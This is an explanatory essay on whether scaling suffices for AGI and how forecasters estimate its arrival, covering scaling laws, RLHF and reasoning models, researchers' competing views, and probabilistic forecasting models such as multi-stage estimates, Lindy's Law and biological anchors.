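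AI may do better in mathematics partly because it can find out more easily that an idea is wrong. A model can check many steps of a proof quickly and reliably, while a training run takes hours and its result depends partly on luck. The models in these two studies were also older than those behind the autumn's mathematical results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in November that the abilities AI research needs were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But that month, five models fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine learning research problems in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

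Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep making huge improvements in engineering. In a comment on his newsletter Import AI, he said there was little evidence of "big paradigm-shifting insights" at the frontier of science, and that these are relatively rare anyway.

### The Einstein Test

Hassabis has proposed a test for insights of that size. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to the news report *DeepMind CEO*. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes a version in which the knowledge stops before 1905 and the model has to find special relativity. Hassabis said current systems "clearly can't".

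A model that passed would have invented a deep new concept, provided that its training data included nothing from after the cut-off. Keeping later material out is difficult, because a modern preface to an old book could reveal the answer, as could practice problems written by people who know what Einstein found.

Passing the test would be weaker evidence that a model can choose its own questions, because the prompt and training text would give it much of the question. The prompt would ask for a better theory of gravity. The training text would include Einstein's 1911 paper arguing that gravity bends light, though the paper predicted only half as much bending as his finished theory did. Astronomers had also known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and the geometry Einstein needed already existed.

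Passing the test wouldn't establish AGI either, although Hassabis claims it would be sufficient. A system could be brilliant at physics but unable to learn an office job. Hassabis also complains that current systems aren't consistent across all domains, and success in one domain wouldn't fix that.

Failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than frontier models now train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data to reason well about anything.

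### ARC-AGI-4

According to Faisal, ARC Prize's planned fourth test will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require producing new ideas rather than applying known ones. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe the test's subject as open-ended innovation.

The designers of any automatic test of invention have to decide in advance what earns points. If they already know a solution, the idea is new only to the machine, as SDPO was to Sol. They could instead score results without knowing how to achieve them, which would leave room for ideas that are new to everyone. In either case, a high score would show that a system can invent ways to reach a goal someone else set, but not that it can pick goals worth pursuing, unless ARC Prize finds a way to score that too. Practice on similar tasks could also raise scores,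 as it probably did on the earlier versions.

### Would people pass?

One objection to these standards is that hardly any humans would meet them. Most well-educated adults never solve an open problem in mathematics, and only one person discovered general relativity. If AGI means matching an ordinary adult, as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues, a machine doesn't need a talent that almost everyone lacks. ARC-AGI-4 would avoid this objection if ordinary people could solve it, as they can its predecessors.

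Hassabis can reply that he is comparing machines with everything the human brain can do, including what Einstein's did. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model that has read more physics than any person, so if the ability existed but were as rare among those copies as it is among physicists, it should sometimes appear. These are good arguments for using the Einstein Test to measure how far machines can go, but the test then compares machines with the best thinkers in history instead of an ordinary adult.

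The objection is weaker against the studies of AI research. A researcher doesn't need to be Einstein to notice that an approach has failed and that another is worth trying while there are still days and money left. Supervisors expect this of doctoral students, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study didn't do it.

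## Whether scale was enough, and what counts as a breakthrough

Language models learned a good deal about containers and common sense as they grew, even though nobody had written a theory of containers or a complete set of rules for common sense. Some researchers conclude from cases like these that the field had most of the ideas it needed long ago and lacked only computing power and data, so more of both will probably close the remaining gaps. Others reply that developers had to add new ideas at several points and will have to do so again. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as a new idea.

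### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". A researcher with fixed computing power and a few years can get better results only by building in knowledge of the subject. This works until computers become much faster and a simpler program that can use the extra speed overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

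Chess and Go are two of Sutton's examples. Another is a 1970s speech recognition contest funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more calculation. In computer vision, researchers spent years writing programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, which neural networks later made obsolete. Chess fits the pattern less neatly than Sutton suggests, and AlphaZero is a better example than Deep Blue, which relied on hand-coded chess knowledge as well as speed.

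"The Bitter Lesson" is about which ideas to look for, though people often take it to mean that ideas don't matter. Sutton named two kinds of method that scale, search and learning, and people had to invent the versions of them that work. In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital, "You need fancy algorithms", as long as they can use more computation.

### What ten times the computation buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a language model gains from more computation. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and tested them on new text. Their measure was the usual prediction error, $-\ln p$, averaged over the tokens. With the model's size and data well chosen, this error fell smoothly as the training computation $C$ grew:

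$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the computation multiplies the error by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. At an error of 3, the model typically gives the right token a 5% chance. Ten times the computation lowers the error to 2.67 and raises that chance to about 7%. Halving the error takes about a million times the computation.

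The return looks poor, but it was predictable. Some of the trends held while the quantities grew more than ten-million-fold, so a company could estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying for it. The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. A network with six very wide layers came within 3% of the error of a similar-sized network with 48 narrower layers.

The law doesn't predict which abilities come with a given error. It also can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable, so later versions add a minimum error that no amount of computation can reduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as descriptions of particular experiments, with no guarantee that they hold elsewhere.

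Even plain scaling needed some research to get right, because the advice from Kaplan and colleagues turned out to be wrong. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 new training runs and found that model size and data should each grow about 3.2 times. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights, using the same computation and four times as much data.

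### The scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 tested the trend far outside the range Kaplan and colleagues had measured, with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI's paper on it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), showed that it could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says that many people scoffed at the expense, and that the general verdict was "A Disappointing Paper".

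Gwern Branwen thought they had missed the point. His 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once someone has a network design that scales, training ever larger versions on enough varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. He contrasts this with a weaker hypothesis he attributes to DeepMind, that people would have to invent counterparts to the brain's parts one by one and could then scale each.

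His argument starts from what is left to learn once a model can spell and write grammatically. Take the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random makes a mistake any reader would notice, but averaged over the sentence, it adds less than 0.02 bits of error per character. Mistakes about who is alive, or what a freezer does, are rarer and add even less. A model that keeps reducing its error must eventually fix these too, so the last small improvements in prediction require the most understanding.

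Branwen says he had never found this argument convincing on its own, because the necessary text might not exist, or models might keep memorising facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind because it improved as forecast and also learned from examples, which nobody had designed it to do. He calculated that it had halved GPT-2's error, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have used logarithms to base 2 for the first number and natural logarithms for the second. With natural logarithms for both, the error fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or by roughly a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller gain in prediction produced the same jump in ability.

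The hypothesis has done better than nearly all its rivals as a guess about what AI lacked. Branwen asked whether people would soon be casually discussing a model 100 times larger, trained on video and pictures as well as text, at the centre of an agent that learned thousands of tasks such as coding. The answer in a note added to the essay in 2025 is "Roughly, yes." By contrast, *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the years after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that little would come of building them.

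Branwen did less well on the details. He doubted that many organisations would change course, let alone start an arms race. When he asked himself which abilities another thousandfold increase in computation would bring, he answered, "I don't know." The system he imagined already included reinforcement learning, so its arrival doesn't show that predicting text was enough by itself.

### What developers added after GPT-3

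GPT-3 was awkward to use. Asked for a poem, it might reply with a list of further requests for poems, since that is a plausible way for the text to continue. In 2022 OpenAI corrected this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared pairs of answers, and a second network learned to give each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

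If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write answers with higher scores. Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way, with only 1.3 billion weights, to answers from the original GPT-3. A hundredfold advantage in size didn't make up for the lack of RLHF, which is a good argument for calling it a breakthrough. But researchers had published the basic method in 2017, and applying it to the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. It mostly drew out abilities the model already had, which is closer to engineering than to a breakthrough.

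The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues put the words "Let's think step by step" before a GPT-3 model's answers, and its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 79%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook updated since, describes this as drawing out reasoning the model can already do. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more on a harder problem. It is hard to call one added sentence a breakthrough, but developers could now improve answers by using more computation after training, which the 2020 scaling laws didn't cover.

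OpenAI's o1 (2024) combined long reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own version in January 2025. During training, one of its models improved from 16% to 71% on a mathematics contest, without any human examples of reasoning in that stage. The method is simple but inefficient. Ilya Sutskever explains in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, that the model may take many thousands of steps before its solution is graded, and that single score is then used to train every step. He thinks a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, would help. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

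GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was close to an experiment on whether scale was enough, because it was OpenAI's largest model so far and did not reason at length. It scored 37% on the same contest, against 9% for the older GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Scale had helped, but reasoning helped much more. A sceptic could still say that reasoning was not a breakthrough, because reinforcement learning was decades old and AlphaGo had combined it with neural networks by 2016. DeepSeek also needed only about four months to match o1, but the speed of the copying is weak evidence. Branwen's essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

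Tool use needed less invention. In December 2021 OpenAI described a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web, and later models learned to run programs and read the results. Programs have called other programs since the early days of computing, and a language model can do it by writing text. But tools removed two limits that a larger network would still have had. Fixed weights can't contain today's news, and multiplying two long numbers token by token is slow and unreliable. Models also had to learn when to use a tool and what to do when it failed, mostly through reinforcement learning.

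Memory in the harness has the weakest claim to being a breakthrough. It made a big difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but it just stores text and shows it to the model again. Someone who thinks memory was the last missing piece might still call it a breakthrough, arguing that the size of the effect matters more than the cleverness of the method.

If a breakthrough is a new idea without which progress would have stalled, reinforcement learning on checkable problems is the strongest candidate of the five. Even that depends on how long one is willing to wait. A model like GPT-4.5 with another thousand times the computation might have caught up with models trained this way, but no company could afford to try. Many ideas in AI make training cheaper rather than making something possible for the first time, so whether they look essential depends on the price of computation.

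### Six landmarks or thirteen

In May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, listed six main discoveries that led to modern language models. He describes the list as approximate. The right-hand column below shows one way to divide the discoveries further.

| Alexander's landmark | A finer division |
|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | Artificial neurons (1943); a network that learns (1958) |
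| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | Several trained layers (1967); backpropagation becomes widely known (1986) |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | Training on graphics chips (2009); shortcuts between layers (2015) |
| Transformer and LLM (2017) | Attention (2014); the transformer (2017); pretraining on general text (2018) |
| RLHF and chatbots (2022) | Learning from human preferences (2017); training to follow instructions (2022) |
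| Chain of thought (2024) | Step-by-step prompting (2022); reinforcement learning on checkable problems (2024) |

The finer list has 13 items, and a historian could easily find 30. A shorter list is just as defensible. Branwen thinks the transformer mainly saved computation and that older designs would probably have worked too, which would remove the transformer from Alexander's list of six. Someone who follows Sutton closely might count only two ideas, learning and search.

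A count of future steps has the same problem. Continual learning requires a system to choose what to learn from, store what it learns without damaging what it knew before, and notice when that knowledge goes out of date. Those abilities could take three breakthroughs, or one method might provide them all. Karpathy says continual learning is three to five big papers away, and LeCun says AI needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, but their numbers can't be compared until they agree on the size of a step. Alexander uses the dates on his list to estimate how long the next landmark will take, which works only if that landmark is about as large a step as the earlier ones.

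He also compares the list to an evolutionary tree and asks which ancestor AGI will share with language models. LeCun expects to keep deep learning but not LLMs. Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. This comparison is more useful for describing a disagreement than a count of remaining steps, because it shows how much existing work each person would discard.

Alexander doubts that the answer matters much for forecasting. He argues that in the past, when more computation stopped improving results under one paradigm, a new paradigm let scaling continue. If language models stop improving, he expects companies to try proposals they already have, find one that works within months, and continue scaling. The move from pretraining to reinforcement learning fits this pattern quite well. But his argument depends on a suitable proposal already being available. Neural networks with several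 layers existed for more than forty years before they dominated the field, partly because computers were too slow and partly because nobody knew how to train deep ones well.

### Amodei's blob of compute

Dario Amodei thinks current methods will probably be enough. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, he describes a document he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He argued there that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven things, including raw computation, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at any scale. Predicting text is one such goal, and earning rewards from a proof checker or human ratings is another. He says performance on many reinforcement learning tasks now improves with more training as regularly as text prediction did.

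Patel objects, much as he had in his December essay, that a humanlike learner wouldn't need special training environments to learn Excel. Amodei replies that GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and what it learned carried over poorly to other text. GPT-2 began to handle tasks it had never seen after training on a wide sample of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other kinds of work, so they won't have to teach every skill separately. He admits that models need far more data than people do, and calls this gap a real puzzle, though one that may not matter.

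Amodei's hypothesis has survived partly because it is broad. It lists a suitable training goal among the ingredients, so reasoning models count as a success for it, though someone else might say that OpenAI had found a missing idea. Amodei says he is least certain about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If developers broadened the training for several years and models still improved only on tasks that had a checker, he would have been wrong about generalisation. He gives a 90% chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He knows a lot about unpublished results, but he also runs a company whose value depends on this forecast.

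### Sutskever's return to research

Sutskever did as much as anyone to make scaling the dominant strategy, so his doubts attracted attention. He told Patel that AI had an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, and was now returning to research "just with big computers". The supply of text is finite, and he doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder, he clarified after the interview that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

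He thinks models lack the ability to generalise as well as people do. He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Models resemble an extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every contest problem there is and then generate more. This could explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test yet fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first.

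Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and neither existed for most of human evolution. He infers that people have a better way of learning than AI models do. He says he has ideas about what it is but can't discuss them freely.

Sutskever also thinks that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. This view is convenient for him because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has less money than its rivals. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales.

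The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute Sutskever, because he expected improvements to continue, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the results depended on new ideas. Stronger evidence against him would be a model built with present methods that could learn an unfamiliar kind of work as reliably as a person and with as little practice. His example of human learning is a teenager who can drive after about ten hours. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3 games is a small step toward such a model, though real work is much messier than a game on a grid.

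### Sutton against language models

Sutton thinks large language models go against the argument of *The Bitter Lesson*, though many people cite it in support of them. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he accepts that the models use enormous amounts of computation, but says they also build in enormous amounts of human knowledge. Researchers in chess and speech recognition had built in human knowledge too, before simpler methods beat theirs. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models in the same way.

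His deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say, not what would happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts, but a chatbot learns nothing from the reply to its answer, so in Sutton's view it has no goal and no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Patel suggested that a text-trained model could be a starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that this needn't fail in principle, but said that in practice it has "always turned out to be bad", because researchers become attached to the human knowledge.

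When Patel brought up models that had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different because its rules are known. Solving a math problem is therefore a kind of planning, whereas a machine has to discover how the physical world works. He calls training on artificial data a big mistake for the same reason. His business partner Khurram Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Engineers would have to work out the dynamics of such flight before they could generate training data, while a drone that learned from experience could discover them itself.

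AlphaZero supports Sutton's view. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and AlphaZero became stronger without using any. But a program can easily play millions of games of Go, and it is given the rules and the result of each game. Nobody has built a system that learned to hold a conversation or write software from experience alone. Sutton's prediction will look increasingly wrong if the best agents of the next decade still start as language models and then learn from experience, and right if a system trained without human text overtakes them.

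### Byrnes and the brain

Steven Byrnes goes further than Sutton and expects AGI to work much more like a brain. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which he regards as one fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. That design has to fit in the human genome, which holds about 750 megabytes of information, most of it not about the brain. So the algorithm can't be very complicated, and Byrnes thinks someone could find it fairly suddenly by experimenting with small models. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might then be enough to train and run a human-level AI.

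Byrnes illustrates the difference by asking how an AI could learn to run a restaurant. People who work with language models tend to suggest collecting thousands of emails and files from successful restaurants, or building a simulated restaurant for training. Human owners start work and figure things out without such preparation, and he expects a brain-like AI to do the same in any job.

A short algorithm can still be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and neuroscientists have studied it for more than a century without extracting a working program. The code for training a language model is also short, so the small size of the genome doesn't show that the brain uses a different method. Critics also point out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, which suggests that scale matters more than the algorithm. A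 defender of Byrnes can answer that they are all trained in much the same way and may share the same weakness.

People have also asked why nobody has found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden leaps in profitable technologies are rare, but he gives the example of wheeled suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier.

He has given a clear example of what language models can't do: write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If one did that, it would be strong evidence that AGI doesn't need a brain-like design. A small system that learned several unrelated jobs from scratch, with about as much experience as a person gets, would be evidence in his favour. The lack of such a system so far counts only a little against him, because he expects progress on them to look unimpressive until shortly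 before they work.

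## Estimating arrival when the number of steps is unknown

Forecasters who think AGI needs new ideas have to estimate how long those ideas will take. Some list the steps they can think of and multiply their probabilities. Others use the timing of the last advance to estimate the next, treat advances as random events, or extend trends in computation and assume that researchers will find the missing ideas along the way.

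### Multiplying the steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives an unusually detailed forecast of this sort. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at somewhere between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The paper calls this "transformative AGI". It is much harder to achieve than AI that matches human thought, because it also requires low prices, good robots and enough chips to do most of the world's work.

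| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
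| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Each percentage assumes that everything above it in the table has gone well, as the rule for combining probabilities requires:

$$P(A \wedge B \wedge C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \wedge B)$$

Missing ideas appear mainly in the top two rows, which together give 24%. If both were certain, the total would rise only to 1.7%. The lowest number in the table, 16%, is for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ calculations a second, and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold in 15 years, but they spread their guess widely because an AGI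 might need far less computation than a brain, or far more. Other estimates of the brain's computation are much lower. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ calculations a second would be enough to match a brain. Someone who accepts his figure would raise the 16% a great deal.

Cost is still a real obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost many times as much per game as the human testers did.

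The best-known objection to this method comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who named the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, and $0.5^6$ is just under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%. As Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains, anyone who sees Trump pass four stages learns that he is a stronger candidate than they thought, and should raise his odds of passing the fifth. Forecasters who only imagine those four wins in advance find it hard to raise the odds far enough.

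Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have had this trouble when estimating the risk from war. They put the chance of a severe war at 40%, mostly because China might invade Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past 2043 at 75%. Taiwan made nearly all advanced AI chips in 2023. But their war estimate is for a world where chip production has already grown enormously. Much of the new production would probably be elsewhere, so a war over Taiwan would do less damage.

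The list may also leave out routes. Trump never faced Silver's sixth stage, a fight at the convention, because he had already won enough delegates. Some of the steps to AGI can likewise substitute for one another, since better algorithms need fewer chips and a better controller can work with a worse robot. The table also has five rows for events that could delay AGI but none for events that could speed it up, such as a government crash programme or an expensive early AGI that works out how to build a cheap one. If such events had a 3% chance of succeeding where the listed steps had failed, they would raise the total from 0.4% to about 3.4%.

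Another problem is that people tend to give each step a moderate probability. Ten steps at 90% each give a 35% chance of completing them all, and ten at 80% give 11%, yet few people can tell an 80% chance from a 90% one. A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these objections and discuss Silver's mistake. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover most routes, and that their only firm commitment is that AGI will run on electrically powered semiconductor chips. They also say they adjusted for earlier successes. In a world on its way to AGI, they expect much faster construction of chip factories, more regulation and a greater risk of war. They invite readers to change the numbers, or to keep only the least likely step in any correlated group. As a check, they ran the same method for 2100 and got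 41%, which they take to show that the method isn't biased toward low answers.

The 2100 column shows that the method can produce a high number, but it is weak evidence that the 2043 numbers are right. Most of the 2100 numbers are 90% or more, and mistakes about how steps affect each other make little difference when every step is nearly certain.

The multiplication itself is correct, so Yudkowsky goes too far in thinking that nobody should reason this way at all. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blogger replies that listing steps makes people think about what has to happen and helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. The blogger, who wanted cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of revival) to work, had used the method to decide whether to sign up, having first chosen what probability would be high enough.

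The title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that the opposite mistake is also possible. An optimist can list five independent routes to AGI, give each a 20% chance of working, and conclude that there is a 67% chance that at least one will. If the true chance of each is 10%, the combined chance is 41%.

### Timing the next advance from the last one

Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, supposes that AGI needs one more advance as big as the LLM, which he dates to the transformer in 2017. He doesn't try to name what is missing, but estimates the wait by applying Lindy's Law to the gap between the two advances. Lindy's Law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

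Suppose $a$ years of the gap have passed and $w$ remain, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. The fraction already over, $a/(a+w)$, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than $t$ years only if this fraction is smaller than $a/(a+t)$, so:

$$P(w > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

By 2026, nine years had passed since the transformer. With $a = 9$, the chance of waiting more than nine years for an advance as big is 9/18, so the median wait is nine years. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five.

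Alexander concludes that people who think LLMs are a dead end have no good reason to relax. Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, they should allow a 25% chance that it appears in three to five years, about when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI. But the formula also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for an advance as big as the transformer, so it supports expecting a very long wait almost as well as a short one.

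The formula has had some success elsewhere. In 1969 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the eight-year-old Berlin Wall and calculated a 75% chance that it would come down within 24 years. It came down after 20. One correct forecast at 75% is little evidence, though, and the formula does less well on Alexander's own list. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of nine years for the next landmark, but deep learning took another 34. In 2016 it would have given a median of six years, but the transformer arrived in one. Neither result contradicts the formula, which gave about a 21% chance of a wait at least as long as the actual one in 1976 and a 14% chance of one as short in 2016. Its predictions are so broad that a few cases can hardly test it.

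The assumption that today is a typical moment in the gap is also doubtful, because people ask about the next breakthrough most often soon after the last one. A month after an advance, the formula gives a median wait of one month for another just as big, which is implausibly short.

The choice of $a$ matters even more. The table applies the formula to different landmarks on Alexander's list.

| The next advance is as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | Median wait |
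|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

To use the formula, a forecaster therefore has to know how big the missing idea is, which is most of what people disagree about. If AGI needs two such ideas, the formula covers only the wait for the first. It may also take time before anyone can make full use of the idea. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander points out that companies spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have.

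Alexander thinks that even if later ideas are harder to find, growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for it, so advances come at roughly constant intervals. The number of AI researchers has been growing unusually fast, so he regards his figures as an upper limit on the wait. But if advances do come at a roughly constant rate, the time since the last one is almost no help in predicting the next, and a different model suits his case better.

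### Random arrivals

A simple model of a constant rate treats each breakthrough as rolling a one on a 20-sided die. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 after 50 failures. A reader makes this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Even just before the winning roll, the player correctly expects to need 20 more, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones.

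If AGI needs $n$ steps, one after another, and each takes $m$ years on average, the chance of finishing within $t$ years is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/m} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{(t/m)^k}{k!}$$

The sum covers every outcome in which steps remain, from none completed to all but one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step takes five years on average. The chance of AGI within five years is then $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, if one step remains, 8% if three remain, and 0.4% if five remain.

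Suppose we have no idea which of these cases is true and give each a one-third chance. The overall chance is the average, 24%, and 88% of it comes from the case with one step left. Two people who agree about how fast research moves can still give very different forecasts if one thinks the single-step case is likely and the other doesn't.

If five years then pass without AGI, the one-step case looks less likely. The chance of not having AGI by then was 37% with one step remaining, compared with 92% for three steps and 99.6% for five. If we started out thinking the three cases were equally likely, we should now give one step about 16%, three steps 40% and five steps 44%. This is a modest shift for five years of evidence, so people who began with different views would probably still disagree.

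One team can work on memory while another works on exploration. If teams work on all the steps at once, AGI arrives when they finish the slowest one, and the chance of finishing all $n$ within time $t$ is $(1 - e^{-t/m})^n$. AI could also speed up the research. The table compares working in parallel with two kinds of speed-up. In one, AI makes all research twice as fast from the start. In the other, each completed step halves the average wait for the next, because better AI does more of the work.

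| Steps left | One after another | All at once | Twice as fast | Each step halves the next wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 63% | 86% | 63% |
| Three | 8% | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| Five | 0.4% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Equal belief in each | 24% | 33% | 41% | 37% |

These changes matter most when many steps remain. If each step halves the next wait, the chance of completing five steps in five years rises from 0.4% to 20%. Someone who believes in strong acceleration therefore doesn't need to believe that AGI is only one idea away. But AI would have to help with the missing steps themselves, not just the programming around them. The models in Epoch AI's test failed to match a recent human invention, so the strongest acceleration was still hypothetical for those models.

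The main objection to the model is that nobody can measure its inputs. The last three gaps on Alexander's list took 14 years in total, which roughly matches an average of five years per step. Over the whole list, which goes back to the 1950s, the average gap is about 14 years, and using that average lowers the chance of completing a single step in five years from 63% to 30%.

The answer also depends on how finely we divide the work. If we split a step that takes five years on average into two that average two and a half years each, the average total wait stays the same, but the chance of finishing within one year falls from 18% to 6% because both steps now have to finish unusually early. As with past breakthroughs, forecasters have no standard step size to use.

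Real research also differs from rolling a die because researchers sometimes know that an idea nearly works, and solving one problem may reveal another that nobody had noticed. The model is still useful for seeing how much of a forecast comes from beliefs about the number of steps.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which she called transformative AI, without estimating how many new ideas it would need. Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* describes her method. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then the enormous amount needed to train a neural network that does as much computation as the brain, using the methods of the time. She then estimated how quickly training would become more efficient, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and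 how quickly companies would become willing to spend more. From these she calculated the year in which someone could afford the training.

She averaged several comparisons, or anchors, rather than relying only on how the brain works from moment to moment. One anchor was based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. Others depended on whether an AI would have to practise tasks lasting seconds or years.

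Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about $10^{23}$ calculations, and Cotra's average put AGI about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion times, further on. If effective computation (the amount available multiplied by how efficiently developers use it) grows by a factor $g$ each year, the time to cross that distance is:

$$\text{years} = \frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

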